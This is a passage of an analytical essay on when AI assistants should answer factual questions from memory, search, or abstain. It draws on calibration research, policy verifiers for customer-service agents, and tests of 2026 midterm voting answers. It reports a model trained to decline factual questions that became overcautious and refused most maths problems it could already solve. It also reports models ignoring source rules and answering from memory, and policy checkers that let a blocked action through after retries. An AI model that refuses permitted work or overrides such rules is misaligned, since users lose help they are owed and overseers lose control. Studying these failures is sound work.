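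An assistant with a search tool can also look the answer up. Let q be the probability that the looked-up answer is right, L the cost of an error and k the cost of the lookup, which includes the user's waiting time. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The expected scores are:

- from memory: p − (1 − p)L
- from a lookup: q − (1 − q)L − k

Subtracting the first from the second shows that a lookup beats memory when:

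(q − p)(1 + L) > k

The left side is the gain in reliability multiplied by the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose memory is right 95% of the time, a lookup is right 99.9% of the time, a right answer earns 1 point, and a lookup subtracts half a point. If an error subtracts 99 points, the left side is 0.049 × 100 = 4.9, far more than 0.5, so the assistant should look the fact up. If an error subtracts only 1 point, the left side is 0.049 × 2 = 0.098, less than 0.5, so the assistant should answer from memory.

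| Action | Expected score if an error costs 1 | Expected score if an error costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.90 | −4.00 |
| Look up | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The model's confidence is the same in both columns, and only the harm of an error differs. Rearranging the inequality shows that the assistant can skip the lookup when its confidence p is at least q − k/(1 + L). This threshold is 75% when an error loses 1 point and 99.4% when it loses 99. As L grows, the threshold approaches q, so when an error would be very harmful, the assistant should look up any fact for which the source is even slightly more reliable than its memory. Requiring a lookup is a simple way to apply this to facts such as helpline numbers.

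The formula also shows when a lookup isn't good enough. With L at 99 and k at 0.5, looking up beats abstaining only if q is above 99.5%. Suppose scammers have planted false customer service numbers, so an open web search returns the right one 98% of the time. The expected score of searching is −1.5, so the assistant should abstain unless it can reach the company's own contact page.

Half a point is also a rather high penalty for a search that takes a second or two. With a penalty of 0.05 points, the assistant should look up the fact even when an error loses only 1 point. Such a small penalty weakens the case for relying on memory, although the penalties add up when an answer contains dozens of facts.

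### Reading a model's confidence

All these formulas treat p as known. In practice developers have to estimate it, and they have several ways to do so.

*Token probabilities* come from the calculation that produces the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option's token can serve as the confidence. For a phone number, the software can multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, but the result also reflects uncertainty about wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on one phone number and still divide it between "+34" and "0034" at the start.

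Later training also distorts token probabilities. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Developers can partly repair this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026) divided GPT-4o's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The best constant was 4.1, so the original probabilities were much too extreme. After the correction, confidence and accuracy differed by less than 5 percentage points on average.

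The correction can't change the ranking of answers, so a wrong answer that had a higher probability than a right one still does. Researchers measure the ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. GPT-4o scored 0.90, but Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, scored only 0.62, so a confidence threshold that works for one model may be nearly useless for another.

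*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each of four models its own earlier answer and asked it to choose from ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected token probabilities did, and the two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. But stated confidence works with any chatbot, including those whose makers don't reveal token probabilities.

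*Agreement between samples* requires asking the model the same question several times. A model that lacks the fact tends to give a different answer each time, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would fail this test. But agreement only shows that the answer is stable. Models can also repeat common human misconceptions, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, so their errors aren't always random guesses. If Gemini Flash gave Fernando's number every time someone asked for the pharmacy's, the samples would agree on the wrong number.

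*Internal probes* read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. A simple probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations for statements labelled true or false. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of judging claims on nine datasets and found that methods based on internal activations generally did better than those based on token probabilities. Earlier probes of this kind had distinguished true from false statements with 60–80% accuracy, which is useful for flagging doubtful sentences but far too low to enforce a 99% threshold. Probes also tend to get worse on subjects that differ from their training data, which weakens the claim that one mechanism covers everything.

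### Does confidence control abstention?

A model might have a usable confidence signal that doesn't affect whether it answers. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first recorded each model's confidence when it had to choose an answer, then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or wording, or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's activations. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where Gemma was confident, did the same for 25 where it was not, and took the difference. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations made it act more confident,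 and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they subtracted the most, 7.0% when they added the most, and 28.2% when they left its activations unchanged.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and is closely tied to confidence. It is less clear that the researchers isolated confidence itself. They selected the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, so the difference they added may partly encode a plain preference for abstaining.

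The intervention also changed how often Gemma answered without changing its underlying knowledge. Among the questions it answered, accuracy fell only from 59.2% at the lowest setting to 53.7% at the highest. Per 1,000 questions, the highest setting produced about 595 more answers than the lowest, and roughly half of them were wrong. The researchers also probed Gemma's activations just before it answered for more information about correctness, but the probe's AUROC was 0.59, no better than that of the token probabilities. Developers therefore probably couldn't have found a much better signal for these questions.

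GPT-4o had a good signal but made poor use of it. When it had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, abstaining avoided 229 errors but gave up 337 correct answers. Skipping the same number at random would have avoided about 205 errors and given up about 361 correct answers, so its choices of what to skip were only slightly better than chance. The instructions may partly explain this, because they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

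A developer also can't simply tell a model what threshold to use. Kumaran and colleagues instructed the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. These models are now old, and they had to answer with a single digit and no written reasoning, so newer ones may follow such instructions better. Developers can also train models to abstain, for example with reinforcement learning.

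### Searching only when in doubt

An assistant can avoid many searches by looking things up only when its confidence is low. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that checks the factual claims in a long answer. It groups the claims by the person, place or thing they concern and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every rating in a group is high, it judges those claims from memory. Otherwise, it runs a search and judges all the claims in the group using a short summary of the results.

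The version built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made an average of 3.14 searches per answer. The earlier search-based systems made at least 15.62, and one made more than 100. The new verifier was also more accurate overall than any of these systems on both tests. Much of the reduction in searches came from reusing evidence for related claims rather than from confidence alone, but the results show that selective searching need not reduce overall accuracy.

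It still accepted many claims that it should have rejected, passing 42% of the unsupported claims on one test and 36% on the other. Models that checked claims without any search passed between 69% and 97% on the first test, so their confidence was a poor guide to which claims were sound. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of these models. Systems that searched far more also made this error often, and two passed 57% and 64% on the same test. Choosing when to search is therefore only part of the problem, since a verifier can also fail to find evidence or misread what it finds.

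This design is weak for lookup-only facts because a wrong phone number that the model rates as high confidence may never trigger a search. The ratings also measure only how likely a claim is to be true, not how much harm an error would do, so the verifier has an estimate of the formula's p but no L. The design makes sense for checking a biography with 40 claims, but much less sense for a message containing one drug dose, where skipping the search saves a second and may leave a dangerous error in place.

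### Results on tests that penalize wrong answers

Tests that count only right answers can hide the benefit of abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave wrong answers to more than three quarters of the questions. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and then tests what happens when the question states the scoring rule.

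Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all tested on SimpleQA at each of four penalties for a wrong answer (0, 1, 3 and 9). The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, the levels that matter for harmful errors, all four were so overconfident that they scored below zero, and each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

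The researchers then added an agreement check. Each model answered twice and gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent, or abstained if it didn't. This improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30. But when the question didn't state the scoring rule, the same check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a company that chose models by accuracy would have rejected it even though it made the assistant more reliable.

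AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes errors the same way for all models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A model gains points for right answers, loses points for wrong ones and loses no points for declining. A score of 0 means that the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

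Scores have since risen sharply. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, Fable answers about 12% incorrectly and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

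Under the scoring rule for a 90% confidence target, which subtracts 9 points per error, those results would give 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. The comparison is rough, since a model that expected this penalty would have reason to decline more often. Still, it shows that ranking first on a test with equal stakes is of little help to a hospital or an election office deciding whether to let the model answer from memory.

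Other models decline much more reliably. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% in their best settings. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next with 8%. A model evidently doesn't need to know much to recognize that it lacks an answer. But a model can easily get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy.

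### Confident errors on arbitrary facts

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. This matters for an assistant because its confidence may be least reliable for the facts that cause the most trouble, such as phone numbers.

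A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about one kind of fact. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, of which 900 concern well-known facts and 100 are phone numbers. If it gets 882 of the well-known facts and 68 of the phone numbers right, its overall accuracy is 95%, which matches its confidence, yet almost a third of the phone numbers are wrong. A developer would discover this only by testing phone numbers separately. High thresholds also need a lot of testing. It takes about 300 correct phone numbers in a row to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that the error rate is below 1%, and the developer would need another 300 correct answers to show the same for drug doses.

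Facts that change cause a different problem, because a model stays just as confident in a clinic's old number after the clinic moves. Further training may not fully solve this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on new answers. The models learned to give the new answer, but they still accepted the old one as correct, along with the new one, when the researchers asked about it. Asking a model to check its own answer may therefore fail to expose an outdated number.

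Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were reliable on share prices and basketball scores for the more recent years, which have more text online. They weren't fully reliable for any year on winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat. A small clinic's phone number is probably more like a lottery number than a share price in this respect.

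The calibration researchers reply that a model doesn't have to guess when it lacks a fact. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". They require the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target, but it doesn't have to state that chance as an accurate percentage. Testers can check whether it meets this requirement by comparing its error rates at different targets. Experiments by Davidson and colleagues offer some support. Their models learned to recognize a correct fact before they could produce it, so a model may be able to reject some of its own wrong guesses.

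Relying on the model's confidence works well when the model is inventing digits, because its uncertainty can be measured. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models suggest that developers can make models act on that uncertainty. The approach works less well for an outdated number, or for a false one that many web pages repeat. In those cases, the model's confidence that its answer matches the training text may be justified, but the text is wrong, and only a current source can reveal the error.

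The model's confidence also can't determine L, the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift. They consider it impractical to set a penalty for each question according to its likely harm, and suggest stating a somewhat arbitrary threshold instead. That works for a benchmark, but, as they acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a child won't specify the penalty for a wrong answer. Somebody has to decide beforehand that questions about doses carry a higher penalty than questions about acronyms, which means sorting questions by subject. Selective abstention was supposed to make a list of subjects unnecessary, but it still needs one to set the penalties.

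## Fixing in advance which facts must be looked up

A designer who already sorts questions by subject to set penalties can go further and list kinds of fact, such as helpline numbers and polling dates, that the assistant must look up regardless of the model's confidence. The assistant then looks up a helpline number even when the model gives the right digits a probability of 0.99.

The best argument for such a list is that a designer knows how much harm an error would do before knowing whether the model will make one. Nobody can predict whether a model will recall a particular clinic's number on a given day, but a wrong number is useless and a wrong dose can injure a child, however confident the model is. Aviation's read-back list rests on the same reasoning, and the formula for choosing among memory, lookup and abstention also supports fixing the list in advance when an error would do great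 harm.

A list is also easier to audit than a confidence threshold. Checking a 99% threshold takes hundreds of test questions for each kind of fact. To check a list, an auditor can open the log of any conversation in which the assistant gave a phone number and search the retrieved pages for that number. If it isn't there, the assistant broke the rule, even if the number was right. Software can run this check on every conversation.

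Page Gardner, who founded the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, comes close to this view. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) says that AI systems that make mistakes about basic facts "should not be in the business of providing them". She was calling for quality controls, though, and did not propose a list of facts or a compulsory lookup.

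The rest of the argument is an inference from dispatch practice. ASTM's reason for scripts is that a doctor can inspect the text beforehand. That reason applies to an AI assistant only when the right text already exists. Deciding whether a feverish child needs to see a doctor tonight takes judgement, and no list of facts can settle it.

### Six tests for a lookup-only fact

A kind of fact is a candidate for the list if:

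1. nobody can work it out from other knowledge
2. it must be exact
3. an error is costly or hard to undo
4. the user can't check it before acting
5. it varies by time or place
6. a source of record exists

Whether a fact must be looked up depends mostly on how exact the answer has to be and how much harm an error would do. If a near miss is good enough, or an error would do little harm, the assistant can usually answer from memory. A model is most likely to get a fact wrong if it varies or if nobody can work it out by reasoning. An easy way for the user to check the answer lowers the risk, but only if the user does check. Whether a source of record exists determines whether the assistant can look the fact up or has to abstain, but it doesn't change how risky guessing is.

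| | Can't be worked out | Must be exact | Costly error | User can't check first | Varies | Source of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By country | The helpline's contact page |
| Paediatric dose | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | By product | The regulator's label |
| Polling date | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | By place and year | The election authority |
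| Court citation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the user | Seldom | The court's records |
| Refund policy | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | By company and date | The company's published terms |
| Boiling point of water | No | Seldom | Seldom | No | With air pressure | Reference tables |

A paediatric dose belongs on the list because software can multiply the dose per kilogram by a child's weight but can't work out the dose per kilogram. A lawyer can look up a citation before filing a document, but someone without a lawyer may not know where to look. A fact doesn't belong on the list just because it varies. The boiling point of water falls with altitude, but a model can calculate the change, and a cook doesn't need the result to a tenth of a degree.

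The date of a US general election follows a rule, the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so a model could work it out. But *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that in tests, Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. Primary dates don't follow a national rule. Early in 2026, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July, and Muse Spark gave the old date.

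A pharmacy's opening hours are a borderline case. They vary, nobody can work them out, and the pharmacy publishes them. An error means a wasted trip for someone who wants shampoo, but it could be dangerous for someone who needs an inhaler at eleven at night. A list sorted only by kind of fact would treat both requests the same. A designer could have the assistant try to detect urgency, but it is simpler to look up all pharmacy hours, because each lookup takes only a second or two. If the lookup fails, though, the assistant withholds a guess that the shampoo buyer would happily have accepted.

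### From the request to the released answer

Suppose a parent writes that her son weighs 14 kilos and asks how much paracetamol he can have. Before the assistant's model drafts anything, a classifier, which can be a smaller language model, compares the message with the list and labels it "paediatric dose". The classifier should flag doubtful cases too, since a missed lookup is much worse than an unnecessary one.

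The software then forces the tool call. Developers can usually require a model to call a named tool before it replies, so the model no longer chooses whether to consult the label. But it often still writes the query, and it can get details such as the product, its strength or the child's weight wrong.

Forcing a call prevents only the errors that come from not making it, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *VAKRA*, a benchmark for agents that use databases and documents, Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) traced where models go wrong on questions that need a single call. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, chose the right tool for 92.8% of the questions. It chose the right tool and filled in the right values for 81.8%, and for 70.4% it also gave a fully correct answer based on the result. So for about 11 questions in every 100, it called the right tool with the right values but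 didn't give a fully correct answer. Most of these answers contained information that neither the question nor the tool had supplied. In the others, the model misread or cut short what the tool returned. An assistant with one drug database has an easier job than an agent choosing among more than a hundred tools, so its error rate should be lower.

After the lookup, the model writes a draft, and the software splits it into claims and classifies each one. This second classification is necessary because the draft may go beyond the parent's question about a dose, for example by including advice to ring a poisons helpline and a number for it. Simple pattern matching can find most phone numbers, dates and quantities with units. A refund rule written as ordinary prose is harder to spot, and detecting it requires another model.

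Next the software checks whether the retrieved text supports each claim on the list. It can compare a phone number digit by digit after removing the spaces. It must also confirm that the number belongs to the organisation named beside it and that the page is the source of record, since scammers can plant false numbers elsewhere. If the label gives a dose per kilogram, ordinary code should redo the multiplication. For a refund rule, a model has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is much less reliable. The verifier that Zheng and colleagues built to check long answers passed more than a third of the unsupported claims.

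Finally, the software releases the claims that passed and withholds or marks the rest. If the label confirms the dose but no source confirms the helpline number, the parent gets the dose without the number.

Two layers of classification catch far more lookup-only facts than one layer does, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests concern such facts. If the request classifier misses 2% of these, 200 get past it. If the claim check then misses 5% of those, only 10 improvised facts reach users. But if the same slang or spelling confuses both layers, close to 200 could reach users. If the request classifier also wrongly flags 3% of the other 990,000 requests, it triggers 29,700 unnecessary lookups, about three times the number of necessary ones.

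### Systems that check an agent against a written policy

Researchers have built similar systems for customer service agents, which read and change a company's records. They usually test these systems on τ²-bench, where a simulated customer asks for help with a flight, an order or a phone contract and the agent has to follow a written policy.

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had a language model turn each company's policy into a graph of required steps. Before each reply to the customer, a separate model, the verifier, reads the conversation, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent instructions. The verifier accepts the customer's statements about their own choices and consent, but it accepts facts and eligibility only when a tool result confirms them, which is close to the rule for a lookup-only fact.

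With GPT 5.4 as the agent, the average share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from the phone company tasks, where the policy prescribes long sequences of steps and the share rose from 19% to 61%. On the shop tasks, it barely changed, from 60% to 61%.

Kang and colleagues also tried putting the graph into the agent's own instructions, without the verifier. On a set of 40 shop tasks, the share that the agent solved in all four attempts fell from 58% to 35%, while the full system reached 73%. On 40 phone company tasks, the share rose from 25% to 33%, while the full system reached 68%. These tests are small, but they suggest that a list pasted into the model's instructions is much less effective than one that other software enforces.

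A simpler check may be enough for a plain prohibition. In 24 airline tasks, the agent had to refuse a change that the policy forbade. Without any check, it succeeded on all four attempts in 75% of the tasks. PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only when the agent proposes a change, raised this to 100%, and the full graph reached 92%. "Never give a phone number that no source has supplied" is a similar prohibition, so a check just before the assistant sends its reply might work well. This is an inference, because τ²-bench tests changes to records, whereas a phone number appears in ordinary text that these checks don't inspect.

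*Think Before You Act* (2026) goes further in separating code from judgement. It presents JevAct, which turns a policy into code and yes-or-no questions. The code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. For questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change, a second model estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". JevAct counts the answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. It sends a proposed change back if the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the policy's rule.

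The most important instruction for turning the policy into questions was not to treat a condition as ruled out just because nobody had discussed it. Without that instruction, the system treated "the user is not travelling" as settled even though nobody had asked. An assistant needs the same instruction for lookups, or it may treat unchecked facts as verified.

JevAct helped all eight agents tested on the phone company tasks. The share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 40% to 81%. On the airline tasks, four agents improved and two got worse. The researchers switched off one check for the airline because it had flagged 26% of the handovers to human staff in conversations that otherwise ended well. A company can't just copy someone else's list, because a check that is useful under one policy can do harm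 under another.

The checker can also be trained. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model to look for invented content, broken rules and wrong tool use before the agent takes each action. For their larger agent, adding the critic raised the share of phone company tasks solved in all four attempts from 11% to 28%, but that test had only 18 tasks. On shop tasks, the share fell from 15% to 13%.

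PolicyGuide and JevAct both eventually stop blocking the agent. PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised change, then lets a repeated attempt pass until the customer writes again. JevAct allows two revisions of a proposed change, then carries out the next proposal without checking it. This prevents a faulty check from blocking a customer indefinitely, which may be a sensible compromise for a seat change. For a child's dose it would be a serious flaw, because a model that produced the same wrong number three times would get it through, whereas a fail-closed system has to keep withholding the number.

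VAKRA tests whether agents obey rules about sources when nothing enforces them. It includes 244 questions with a written policy that specifies which tools or document collections the agent may use. The scoring software fails any answer for which the agent consulted a forbidden source, even if the answer is correct. A correct answer from memory also fails, because the tool results have to contain the information. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost points by answering from memory when it should have searched the documents.

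For some of these questions, the policy rules out every source that has the answer, so the agent should recognize that it can't answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash did so only 2.4% of the time, GPT-5.5 4.9%, and the best of the 11 models 17.1%. The percentages imply about 82 such questions, so Claude and Gemini got two right each. Naik and colleagues suggest that Claude fails to detect when a policy makes a question unanswerable and gives an answer anyway. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41% of the questions where the policy made no difference to the answer, so the mere presence of a policy didn't cause its failures. Newer models may do better, but these results are a strong reason not to rely on a written rule alone.

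### Voting information in the 2026 US midterms

Voting rules meet nearly all the tests, and a voter who misses a deadline can't undo it. During the 2026 midterms, AI companies promised to direct people to official sources. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among its election safeguards. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude's source of record for questions about polling places and other voting logistics would be a verified database from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. OpenAI also partners with Democracy Works.

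The database exists because there is no single official page to copy. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* explains that every election jurisdiction publishes voting information differently. The organization's researchers collect it through their contacts with election offices, verify it and update it when something changes.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as answering questions about the midterms more freely. The share of US conversations with Claude that touched on elections and voting rose from about 0.5% in a week that Anthropic sampled before mid-October to more than 5% on Election Day. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concludes that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources.

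Outside tests had worse results. Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or wrong fact, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

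The result for Claude is somewhat uncertain because some of the answers may predate the Democracy Works link. News of the link came out in mid-October, and the nonprofit published its results on 26 October.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Schaul and Duncan found that the companies' data partnerships had not prevented significant errors, and that many errors came from websites that themselves appeared to be partly AI-written. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google AI and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

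In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models questions about ten states, with web search on. They tested all but Muse Spark through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack safeguards that voters would get in an app. In English, 29% of answers to ordinary voter questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%. The average across all six models was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

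If developer interfaces lack those safeguards, a list that works only in an AI company's own app won't protect people who reach the same model through another business's product. That business would have to build its own list, and may not know it needs one.

In the same test, answers that cited no source were much worse, and only a third were complete. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched for these answers, which would support requiring a lookup. The difference doesn't prove that searching would have fixed the answers, because the models may have skipped searching more often on certain questions.

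A lookup can also return an old rule. In 2026, Arizona voters whose ballot signature didn't match their records had five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem, until Sunday 8 November. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the previous rule of five business days, which would have ended on Tuesday 10 November. Since nearly all the models made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the current rule was hard to find online. They advise election offices to remove outdated pages and PDFs from their websites. Before treating a page as the source of record, the software therefore has to check which election it is about, even if the page has an official address.

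### What a list can miss

The list will miss facts that nobody thought to include, such as the safe load of a ceiling hook. One remedy is to have a classifier check each request against the six tests as well as the named kinds of fact. It could flag the ceiling hook because the value must be exact and an error could injure someone. The classifier would also make mistakes, so developers would still need to review conversations and add the cases it missed. An assistant can also search whenever its confidence in an unlisted fact is low, as long as high confidence never cancels a lookup that the list requires.

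A fact that must be looked up can also come up in a long answer to a question about something else. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but a ballot without it can still count in 2026 if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the four digits, and four of those explained that a matching signature could make up for missing digits.

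Claim checking can catch false statements in such an answer, but not omissions. A draft that mentions the four digits and leaves out the signature check contains no false claim, but it may lead the voter to throw away a ballot that would have counted. For rules with exceptions, the list has to specify which facts belong together, so that an answer about the digits must also include the signature check. This is closer to PolicyGuide's graph of required steps than to a list of single values, and it takes much more work to maintain.

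### Who is responsible for the list

Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, choose the source for each entry and notice when a rule changes. A company is the natural choice to do this for its own policies, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission".

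One tribunal's decision doesn't bind courts in other countries, but it gives companies a practical reason to put their refund rules on the list of facts an assistant must look up. Air Canada could have checked the chatbot's claim more easily than anyone, because it had written the policy. Moffatt had asked the airline through its website and had little reason to suspect that the answer was invented.

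It is less clear who is responsible for facts that nobody in the conversation maintains. Democracy Works maintains voting data, but de la Fuente and colleagues point out that AI companies tend to form partnerships with organizations like this before major national elections. That leaves primaries, local elections and off-year elections less well covered, even though their dates and rules change too.

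Helpline numbers raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. A charity that changes its number can correct its own contact page the same day. But if an AI company has copied the number into a database, the assistant will keep giving out the old one until the company updates its copy.

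## Training the habit into the model

The best argument for training is that it can protect people in products where nobody has built a list or a checker. If an AI company has trained its model to decline when it lacks a fact, a pharmacy that rents the model for its website gets a chatbot that declines too. A trained habit could also cover the ceiling hook and other facts that no list mentions.

Instructions alone are a poor substitute for training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that they could decline to answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. The somewhat newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the penalty rose, though not enough.

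### Teaching a model to write "I don't know"

In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, developers find questions that the model can't answer, replace the correct answers with "I don't know", and train the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of R-Tuning for comparison. In that version, the model answered each training question 256 times, and the label became "I don't know" if none of the answers was correct.

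The method cuts errors but can make a model far too cautious. Wei and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It declined 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model could do the maths before this training, so it had evidently learned to decline without learning when it should.

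### A reward for declining

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and the training software makes the better ones more likely. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1.

The software doesn't use these rewards directly. It compares each response with the others in its group and computes an *advantage*:

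advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four responses to a question about a little-known clinic, declining to answer in two and giving wrong numbers in the other two. Under a two-value reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, all four responses score −1. Because every score equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

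TruthRL's reward gives each "I don't know" a score of 0 and each of the two wrong numbers a score of −1. The average of the four scores is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each "I don't know" has an advantage of +1 and each wrong number has an advantage of −1. The model becomes more likely to decline this question. If two responses had been correct and two had declined, the scores would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and declining would have an advantage of −1. The same reward can therefore encourage or discourage abstention, depending on the model's other responses to the question.

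Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model, on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. They tested both models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the input. Llama had these results on CRAG with documents:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-value reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
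| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

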